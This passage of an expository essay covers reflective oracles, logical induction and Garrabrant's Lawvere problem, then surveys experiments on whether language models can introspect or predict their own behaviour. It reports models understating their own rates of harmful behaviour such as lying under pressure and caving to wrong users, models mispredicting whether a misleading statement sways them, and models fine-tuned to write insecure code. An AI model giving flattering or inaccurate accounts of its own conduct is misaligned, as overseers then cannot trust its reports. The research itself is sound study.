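In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano applied the same idea to programs. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it can't calculate. Their oracle answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may consult the oracle themselves. Each question names a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows two rules:

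- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is "yes".
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is "no".

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random. This covers programs that output 1 with probability exactly p and some programs that may run for ever.

By the recursion theorem, a program can ask about itself and then do the opposite:

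```
def contrary():
    if oracle(contrary, 1/2):
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to this question. Then `contrary` outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, so q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1. So q must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 half of the time, which is the borderline case where the oracle may answer at random.

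The same reasoning applies to games. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who favours one side gives the opponent an advantage. If both players are programs that use the oracle to predict each other and choose the better reply, both must show heads and tails equally often. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that such programs play Nash equilibria in general, and they used Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist.

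No program can replace the oracle. If a program could calculate the probability of a "yes" to any desired precision, a contrary program could calculate it for the question about itself and, without tossing a coin, output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The contrary program would therefore always give the same output. If that output were 1, the oracle would have to answer "yes" with certainty, so the program would output 0 instead. If it were 0, the oracle would have to answer "no" with certainty, so the program would output 1 instead.

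However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce, for each of the oracle's probabilities, an endless series of estimates that approaches the correct value. One generally cannot tell how close the estimates are at any point, so a contrary program has no reliable estimate to act against.

### Prices for sentences about their own price

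Logical induction replaces the oracle with an ordinary algorithm that improves over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Every day the algorithm sets new prices, while another program lists more theorems.

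The traders on this market are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a trader could spot a pattern not reflected in the prices, such as every sentence in some easily generated list turning out to be true, it could keep buying those shares cheaply forever. So the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

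For each day n, let Sₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, Sₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could make unlimited profits by buying. If the price were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The same holds for any other margin around 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Sₙ approaches 0.8 as n grows.

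Each Sₙ is still true or false, depending on whether that day's price is slightly below 0.8. Traders can't exploit this, because the amount they buy must be a continuous function of the price, which rules out strategies such as "buy at 0.7999 but not at 0.8". This restriction serves the same purpose as the hidden coin toss in Foster and Vohra's result. It also lets the algorithm find prices each day at which the traders it is considering can't profit. The algorithm does this using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the crossing-the-diagonal argument to several dimensions. Another theorem in the paper implies that the fraction of true sentences among S₁ to Sₙ keeps returning to values near 0.8.

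The incompleteness theorems still limit what the prices can settle. If the market uses a consistent theory T, the price of a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute, such as T's Gödel sentence, approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. The price of Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, also stays below 1 in the limit. But a logical inductor can become confident in bounded versions of that statement. For any computable function f, the price on day n of the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

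These results are all about the long run. They give no useful bound on how many days the prices take to become accurate, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

### A space with an agent for every policy

In a March 2017 post, *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant asked whether all these self-referring agents could belong to a single mathematical space. Formally, he asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. A topological space is a set with enough structure to define which functions are continuous.

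The points of X stand for agents. Each agent observes another agent and takes one of two actions, and E(a, x) is the probability that agent a takes the first action when it observes agent x. A policy gives the probability of taking the first action for each agent that might be observed. Garrabrant wanted small changes in an agent to make only small changes in its policy, and every continuous policy to belong to some agent. That is, he wanted a continuous representation table with a row for every continuous function.

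A positive answer would also connect two families of theorems. Lawvere's theorem would then apply to the table and show that every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's theorem, which usually has a quite different proof.

The usual diagonal argument can't show that X doesn't exist, since every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. The argument does work if a circle replaces the interval, because a rotation can move every point. Sam Eisenstat ruled out a stronger version of the question, in which the map from agents to policies must have a continuous inverse. With such an inverse, Lawvere's proof would give a continuous way to choose a fixed point of every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. But the function that adds t to a number and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 has only 1 as a fixed point when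 t is positive, and only 0 when t is negative, so the chosen point must jump as t passes through zero.

David Simmons proved a negative result for spaces with a distance between points, under the condition that the table and all the policies are uniformly continuous. This means that the precision needed in the input depends only on the precision wanted in the output, and is the same everywhere. An agent that can always compute its response to a given precision with a fixed amount of work has such a policy. A short version of the argument is as follows. Uniform continuity supplies a distance d such that, in every row of the table, the entries for two agents closer than d differ by less than 1/2. If x and y are two different agents closer than d, consider the policy that assigns to each agent z the smaller of 1 and

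(distance from z to y) / (distance from x to y).

This policy is uniformly continuous, but it changes from 0 at y to 1 at x, so it isn't in the table. If no two agents are that close, every policy is uniformly continuous and Cantor's argument applies. Simmons also dealt with merely continuous policies, for a class of spaces that includes Euclidean space of any dimension.

In January 2019 Stuart Armstrong ruled out all manifolds, which are spaces that look like Euclidean space close up, and all unions of countably many manifolds. His proof uses compactness. Roughly, a space with distances is compact if it has no missing points and cannot contain infinitely many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. A manifold in the usual sense is a union of countably many compact pieces, and continuous maps take compact pieces to compact pieces, so the space of policies would also be such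 a union. Armstrong showed that it is too large for that, even if we consider only how policies behave on a single sequence of agents and its limit.

### McCallum's claim and what remains open

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims a negative answer for every space X whose continuous functions into [0, 1] have a suitable topology. He supposes that one of these spaces gives a positive answer and takes a small model of analysis that contains a copy of it. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself in the model should have a fixed point in the model. But McCallum says that one can choose the model so that some of these functions have no fixed point there.

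That last step doesn't work for the interval. Let f be a continuous function in the model. If f(1/2) equals 1/2, then 1/2 is a fixed point. If f(1/2) is larger than 1/2, there is a fixed point between 1/2 and 1, and if it is smaller, between 0 and 1/2. Repeating this with the midpoint of the remaining interval either finds a fixed point exactly or computes it to any precision. The models McCallum uses contain everything that a program can compute from their members, so they contain this fixed point too. The known counterexamples need a second dimension. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) cites one by V. P. Orevkov, a continuous map from a square to itself that moves every point in a universe where all functions are computable. McCallum's proof therefore does not settle the question as it stands.

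He also gives a weaker positive result, in which the agents are sequences of zeros and ones whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. The set of agents has two topologies. It is called A′ with the finer topology, which makes more functions continuous, and A″ with the coarser one. McCallum describes a continuous map from A′ onto the continuous policies on A″. Higuchi points out that Lawvere's argument also requires any continuous function of an agent and its policy with values in [0, 1] to be continuous on A″, which the existence of the map does not guarantee.

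McCallum's example can't meet this condition. The condition would make the map from agents to policies continuous on A″ as well. Since A″ is compact, the space of policies would have to be compact too. But one policy returns an agent's first digit, another its second, and so on, and any two of these differ by 1 on some agent. No subsequence of these policies converges, so the space isn't compact.

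When McCallum announced his paper in *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, he also claimed an application to agents with limited computing time. Alex Mennen replied with a proof that the claim was vacuous, and McCallum accepted the correction. Higuchi's survey describes the paper's scope but does not reproduce its topological proofs. Garrabrant's original question therefore still seems open, except for the classes of spaces that Simmons and Armstrong excluded.

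### Positive answers in other settings

In November 2017 Eisenstat showed that the answer is yes if one replaces continuous functions with functions that programs can compute using a reflective oracle. Let E(a, x) be the probability that program a outputs 1 on input x. Programs that never answer would leave blanks in the table, but with a reflective oracle the following procedure replaces a with a program that always answers:

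1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Ask the oracle whether a outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than the midpoint of the interval.
3. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, output 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no", then stop.
4. If it lands tails, keep the upper half of the interval after a "yes" or the lower half after a "no", and return to step 2.

Suppose *a* outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The procedure then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., where the terms follow the binary digits of 0.7 and add up to exactly 0.7. It also works in borderline cases, where either answer leads to the correct probability. If *a* runs for ever, the procedure still stops with probability 1, because the coin eventually lands heads.

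The resulting table has no blanks and has a row for every function from inputs to probabilities that a program can compute in this way. If we apply the diagonal argument to it, replacing each diagonal entry p with 1 − p, we get a program whose own diagonal entry is 1/2. Eisenstat also derived Brouwer's theorem from the table, but noted that this is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist already uses Kakutani's generalisation of that theorem.

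Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asked for a stronger property. For any continuous rule that assigns a policy to each agent, some agent should already have the policy the rule assigns to it. This would guarantee a FairBot, which cooperates with each opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it, and an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p if the opponent cooperates with probability p. When the two play each other, each cooperates with probability 1/2, whereas no pair of yes-or-no choices would satisfy both definitions. Eisenstat used Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that the table built from a reflective oracle has this stronger property, so FairBot exists there.

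Bauer and Hanson found a table even closer to what Lawvere's theorem requires, in a topos, which is a mathematical universe with a different logic. In their topos, a single infinite list contains every real number, and another contains every sequence of numbers from [0, 1]. The second list is a table whose rows and columns are numbered by whole numbers, with a row for every function from whole numbers to [0, 1]. By Lawvere's theorem, every function from [0, 1] to itself then has a fixed point, and so does every function from a square or a cube of any dimension to itself.

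The construction starts from a sequence of numbers that Joseph Miller discovered. A program can receive the sequence only through some description of its terms, and the same number can have several descriptions. In binary, for example, both 0.1000… and 0.0111… stand for 1/2. If program n uses Miller's sequence to compute a number, and gets the same result whichever description it receives, then that result is the nth term of the sequence. So no such program can compute a number missing from the sequence.

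In Cantor's first proof that no list contains all real numbers, which predates the diagonal argument, one repeatedly chooses a smaller interval that avoids the next number on the list. When either of two intervals would avoid that number, a program carrying out this method may choose differently depending on how the sequence is described. Different descriptions of the same sequence can therefore lead to different results, so the method doesn't count as computing a number from the sequence. Miller again uses a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to prove that his sequence exists, and Bauer and Hanson remark that it is ironic to build this universe with such classical results.

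But the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, does not hold in the universe, and neither does a principle that allows infinitely many choices at once. Cantor's diagonal argument still works there for sequences of zeros and ones, so no list contains them all. This causes no contradiction, because one can't show there that every real number has a binary expansion. No function on the real numbers has a jump in the universe, but Bauer and Hanson could not determine whether every function there is continuous. Their result therefore doesn't answer Garrabrant's question, which concerns continuous functions on spaces in ordinary mathematics.

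### Agents that predict themselves

A player who uses Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, can learn to predict its opponents if it gave their actual strategies some probability at the start. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this requirement in 1993, and it became known as a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the opponents learn in the same way. Suppose each player considers all the strategies that a program can compute. The best response is then generally not computable, so a player who adopts it uses a strategy that the others never considered. Adding these best responses to the list changes the best response, and the same problem arises again.

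Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve this problem in 2016. If the players consider all strategies that a program with the oracle can compute, the best response is also one of these strategies. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor gave a fuller account in 2025. They showed that in repeated games whose rules the players know, the players' behaviour approaches an equilibrium in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. When the players have to learn the game, they can get close to an equilibrium by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

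Wyeth and colleagues also apply their results to an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning it. A planning agent compares whole courses of action, whose number grows rapidly with each further step. A self-predicting agent forecasts what it will do later, works out how good each immediate action would be if that forecast were right, and takes the best one. To learn accurate forecasts, it has to include its own strategy among the possibilities it considers, but that strategy depends on the forecasts. The oracle makes it possible to construct a set of strategies that includes the agent's own. When the agent would contradict a definite forecast, the oracle makes it choose at random. Because the oracle is only limit-computable, real programs can approximate these agents but can't compute how accurate the approximation is at any given time.

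In a 2025 paper on agents that are part of the world they predict, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues study how self-prediction affects games between similar agents. Their agents are uncertain about their own future actions as well as everyone else's. An agent that thinks another player may be running the same algorithm can therefore treat its own action as evidence about what the other will do.

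For example, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it treated the opponent's choice as independent of its own, defecting would be better whatever the opponent did. Meulemans and colleagues show that self-prediction can lead to forms of cooperation that the usual kind of agent can't reach.

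Some decision theorists would reject the calculation, because they judge an action only by what it causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. The calculation also depends on the agent's initial beliefs about how similar the other player is. If the agent expected a matching choice with probability 0.5, defecting would give it 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5.

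## From 2024: what language models know about themselves in experiments

A reflective oracle lets an agent learn to predict its own behaviour accurately, but no program can compute one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to rely on what they learned in training. Training adjusts billions of weights so that the model can continue text, and nobody programs a self-model into it. Since 2024, researchers have measured what these models can report about themselves.

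A model's accurate report about itself can have several sources. The model has privileged access if its report draws on internal information that an outside observer can't reliably recover from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, uses a definition of this kind. The model may instead be drawing on a generalisation about itself that it stored during training, or guessing plausibly from the question and what it has read about AI systems. All of these can produce the same sentence, so an experiment needs a comparison that distinguishes them.

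### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models could predict their own answers better than a second model could. They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further, on facts about its own answers, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts. One question was whether a company should charge customers for software updates, with "Let's do it!" and "This is unnecessary" as the options. Separately, the model had to predict whether it would choose the option that makes more money. On new kinds of questions, each model predicted its own answers better than the second model did.

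Binder and colleagues concluded that the models have privileged access, since both predictors had learned from the same behavioural data. The model may simply compute the answer it would give and read the property from that answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation counts as privileged access, but add that it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own states.

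*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, tested 21 open models without this special training. Researchers can find out which of two sentences a model treats as grammatical by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them or by asking it. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's probabilities. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. They suggested that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely.

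Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, discusses both results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. But he does not think the results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

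A language model's guess about itself can easily be mistaken for introspection, as a dispute about temperature shows. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count one model's correct inference of its own temperature as a minimal case of introspection, but not another model's description of its "creative" writing process. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the temperature reports in later tests followed the style of the text. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting. A different model that saw only the request and the sentence inferred the temperature just as well.

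### Tendencies acquired in training

Another approach is to give a model a new tendency and see whether it can describe it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models to make risky decisions and others to write insecure computer code, without training them to describe these tendencies. When asked, the risk-taking models described themselves as inclined to take risks. The models trained to write insecure code produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

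General knowledge about AI systems can't explain these reports, because the models had that knowledge before the new training. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the models learned a generalisation about themselves more than the idea that they observe their own decisions. Fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen the idea of risk in everything a model writes, including its descriptions of itself.

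Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made guessing harder by fine-tuning models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. For example, a model might learn to choose flats by giving the rent a weight of 0.7 and the amount of light a weight of 0.2. The models reported their weights accurately, though they could not have guessed them from common sense. Singh and colleagues consider the controls strong, but repeat a caution from Plunkett's paper that the models may have stored these facts about themselves in training, without monitoring their decisions as they make them.

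### Recent models and their forecasts

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of questions about their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately whether the statement would change their answer, both models replied that it would not.

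Another example shows that a model may predict its own behaviour from what is standard practice instead of from what it actually does. Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how likely its solution to a programming task was to use any of a list of built-in functions. It reasoned that `max()` was the standard choice and gave a probability of 0.92. Only one of its five actual solutions used any of the listed functions. The estimate may be reasonable for programmers in general, but it was too high for Claude.

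Raw accuracy can be misleading in such tests, because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases would be right 95% of the time if it always predicted no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule that uses only the model's overall rates. On the resulting scale, 0 means no improvement on that rule, and the maximum is 1. The best average was 0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1, so the models had some information about particular cases, but not much.

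This benchmark does not test where the information comes from. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by changing whom the question was about. They measured behaviour in nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. For each situation, they asked a model to predict how often it would behave in a certain way or, in other versions of the question, how often "capable AI agents in general" would.

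The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means there is no such relation.

| Information provided | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
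| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information made the models' answers more accurate, but asking about the model itself did not. When models were given the exact questions, each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53.

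A generic answer would be good enough if all models behaved alike. They nearly did on a test of general knowledge, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. The share was as high as 97% in some tests where a model acts as a customer-service agent, but those tests are harder to forecast because the model sees only the beginning of a long interaction. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the five evaluations with a single question and answer.

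A question about AI agents in general might also lead a model to imagine its own response. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the surrounding text so that it never addressed the model as "you". The correlations were 0.37 for the question about the model itself and 0.38 for the general one.

The study included three of the more powerful models of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their self-reports were only 0.02 better than those of smaller models. The uncertainty range for this difference runs from 0.12 worse to 0.17 better, so a modest improvement is possible.

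Models consistently gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. From a description alone, the difference was 15 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar traced part of it to the type of answer. When a question contained "you", models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly zero, whereas they more often estimated a frequency when asked about agents in general.

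### Injected concepts

The experiments so far compare a model's words with its behaviour. In 2025 Lindsey changed a model's internal state and asked about that. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. The test works as follows:

1. Record the activations for text about a concept, such as bread, and for neutral text. The difference is a vector that stands for the concept.
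2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials.
3. In those trials, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at a chosen layer.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of the trials with an injection and almost never reported one that had not occurred. The visible text is the same with or without an injection, so the difference in the answers must come from the activations. In that sense the test ensures privileged access. But a bread vector can make a model write "bread" without the model observing its own state, while the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some researchers therefore consider a model's claim that an injection occurred stronger evidence than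 its naming of the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among usable answers, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Even at the best layers, Qwen named the right concept in only 13.9% of trials and Llama in 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injection, so the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

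Some of the positive answers seem to come from a general tendency to say yes. At one setting, injections led Qwen to report the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials and, in 16.3%, to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. But at the layers Lederman and Mahowald selected for closer study, it answered yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of these other questions.

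The wrong guesses suggest that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate processes. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses would probably be related to the injected concept. In another version, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply, so that it read "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming improved more than detection at every layer.

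Final answers may also show only part of the signal. In trials where the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a signal in the answer probabilities of another Qwen model, even though its experiment injected the vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation. Fine-tuning can make the signal appear in the final answers. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, one fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of new concepts correctly, without false alarms.

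### Self-monitoring or a sign that something is odd

Singh and colleagues give the most thorough deflationary account of these results. They ask whether a report about internal states depends on those states, and whether it involves a representation of them. The second test is stricter, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size could be very accurate without representing the activations as states of the system.

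Some experiments fail the first requirement. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model examples and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well. When they grouped the sentences using the activations in an arbitrary way, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if it had always chosen the larger group.

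The injection test meets the first requirement, so Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and should relate everything to it. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when the options included text manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The models therefore seem to respond to something unusual, whatever its cause.

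Together with Blandfort and Pawar's results, this suggests that a model's apparent self-knowledge may consist of a general theory of AI assistants and a crude ability to detect unusual processing. The theory would explain why questions about other systems work as well as questions about the model itself, and the crude detection would explain why a model can notice an injection and then guess "apple".

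Parts of this account have good replies. A system can monitor its own state without knowing what caused it, as a person can notice feeling dizzy without knowing why. Singh and colleagues grant the general point and do not claim that models lack introspection. The alarm also carries information that someone reading the prompt would not have. A model could not infer Plunkett's random weights from a general theory of AI assistants, and such a theory does not easily explain the advantage Binder found that a model had over a second model with the same training data.

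These replies suggest that a model can access particular facts about itself, sometimes only after special training, but not that it can look up its general tendencies when asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broader survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and the results seem to depend largely on which of these abilities an experiment tests.

### Training a model on its own record

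Blandfort and Pawar compared the two abilities directly. Following Binder's method, they fine-tuned four models on 30,000 examples to predict properties of a single response, such as its second word. They then tested whether the models had also become better at describing how they behave across many situations:

| Model | Correct predictions about single responses | Correlation of general self-reports with behaviour |
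|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Predictions about single responses improved greatly, while general self-reports barely changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. When a model processes a prompt, it already computes much of what determines its response, and training only has to connect this information to its prediction. No single computation contains the frequency of a behaviour over thousands of prompts, so a model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

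Training on these frequencies can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. They measured how often a model agrees that it has some trait when agreeing means answering "yes", and how often when it means answering "no", then fine-tuned models to predict the difference. After one round, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training but only 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so it was partly predicting its old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but their figures for it show the opposite, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new.

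A fixed point here would be a model whose behaviour stays the same when it learns to predict that behaviour, like the restaurant that attracts exactly 80 guests after a forecast of 80. Gemma almost reached one in a single round, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. The training procedure does not reverse each prediction, so there is no general reason why a fixed point should not exist.

Better self-predictions do not always indicate privileged access. Zeng and colleagues raised three smaller models' average scores by rewarding them for accurately predicting their own behaviour. When they repeated Binder's comparison, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. On one task, however, a Qwen model and a GPT model did show an advantage for self-prediction. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to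 report internal signals, but acknowledges that its results leave open whether models have privileged access without such training. To test this, it proposes training a different model to make the same predictions.

### What a diagonal failure would look like

In the prediction tests above, researchers measure the behaviour separately from the prediction. GPT-5.5 would have been right if it had predicted that the misleading statement would change its answer. A diagonal failure can occur only when the behaviour depends on the prediction.

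The simplest test would be to instruct a model to write A or B as a prediction of the next letter it will write, and then to write the other one. Like the contrary agent, a model that follows this instruction makes its own prediction false. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. In the nearest tests, a model predicts a property of its response to another prompt, such as the second word, and that response doesn't depend on the prediction.

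*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the opposite case. A model trained to predict text may come to treat its own output as the text it has to predict. Whatever it writes is then a correct prediction, so the need to be accurate doesn't limit what it writes. In terms of the diagonal argument, every output is a fixed point.

On its own, the simple test would mostly measure whether the model follows instructions. A model that writes the same letter twice has predicted correctly but disobeyed. A useful experiment would therefore compare several tasks:

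| Task | Can an obedient model predict the letter correctly? |
|---|---|
| Write a forecast, then the same letter | Yes, with either forecast |
| Write a forecast, then A if a given number is even and B if it is odd | Yes, with one forecast |
| Write a forecast, then the other letter | No |
| Predict, in a separate conversation, the second letter in the previous task | Yes, if its choice there is predictable |
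| State a probability for A, then write A if it is below 50% and B otherwise | Not with certainty, since 0% leads to A and 100% to B |

In the third task, the forecast would be wrong in every trial where the model follows the instructions, no matter how large or well trained the model is. The forecast could be right in the second task, because the letter does not depend on it, and in the fourth, because the model acts in a conversation that does not contain the forecast.

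The diagonal argument guarantees an error only in specially constructed cases, where giving an answer makes it false, so it doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong about its code or its arithmetic. In each of the published experiments, the model could give a correct answer without making it false. The errors vary from one task to another, and training reduces many of them. Other models often make similar errors about the same behaviour, which suggests a lack of information or a misleading general theory.

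*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that a language model normally has to estimate its own response because it can't run itself on the prompt. This practical limit may explain some errors. The paper attributes poor self-prediction to a "core limitation" in how current models represent their behaviour. Telling a model to imagine its response doesn't remove that limitation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change an input just enough to reverse their own decision. Explicitly telling them to predict their response to the changed input left the overall results largely the same.

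A developer could, however, let a model test the prompt on a copy of itself or consult a record of its past behaviour. The model could then answer many of the questions in these tests, but it still couldn't forecast its behaviour correctly if it had to contradict its own forecast.

Lack of computing time might also explain some errors, since a short answer may leave too little room to reproduce a long calculation. If this were the main cause, letting models reason at length before answering should help consistently. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, longer reasoning raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, it left self-reports based on a description largely unchanged but improved predictions based on the exact test questions for two of the three larger models.

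## 2026: the claim that no learned self-model can be complete

Training reduced many of the errors that researchers found in language models' self-knowledge. But in essays on his own website, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack claims that every system's model of itself has a gap that no amount of training, data or computing power can close. He offers a computer-checked theorem as proof.

Douglas Hofstadter described an earlier version of this idea in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that the limiting theorems of logic and computing suggest a critical point in a system's ability to represent its own structure, and that passing it "guarantees that you can never represent yourself totally". His conclusion is false in one sense, because by Kleene's theorem a program can work with its own complete text. Spivack uses "complete self-model" in a different sense, which he defines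 exactly.

### The claim at its strongest

In *Representational Incompleteness*, Spivack defines a parametric self-model as a function s(a, x), where a and x are possible states of a system. s(a, x) is how the system represents state x while in state a, so s(a, a) is how it represents its current state. The function is a table of these representations, with a row for each state.

Let f be an operation on the values that has no fixed point. The theorem is that the function taking each state a to f(s(a, a)) is never a row of the table. Spivack calls this missing row a blind spot. He finds it in neural networks, formal theories, human minds and organisations, since the theorem assumes nothing about arithmetic, computability or size. A neural network is therefore not exempt just because it is not a formal theory or a Turing machine.

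*Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem* applies the theorem to AI. A larger model, more training data or access to the model's own weights would change the table, but the new table would also be missing a row. The paper concludes that no AI system can be fully interpretable to itself, that a model reasoning step by step about its own reasoning will always leave something out, and that scaling cannot lead to complete self-understanding.

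The theorem belongs to a programme called Reflexive Reality, which includes a core suite of 93 papers. Spivack's *Table of Contents* lists a paper with the same title as the first essay and a public archive of the formal proof. That paper claims to rule out six ways around the theorem, such as using a partial self-model or substituting one model for another. Other papers in the programme claim to derive the basic structure of particle physics and a formal theory of consciousness. Spivack writes that the ideas are his own and that he used AI to test them, to help formalise the proofs and to draft text. No independent assessment of the theorem or of his reading of it seems to have appeared.

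### The proof and its relation to Lawvere's theorem

The proof is the table argument for sets, with s in place of E and f in place of g. Spivack checked it with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A version of the theorem takes three lines in Lean:

```
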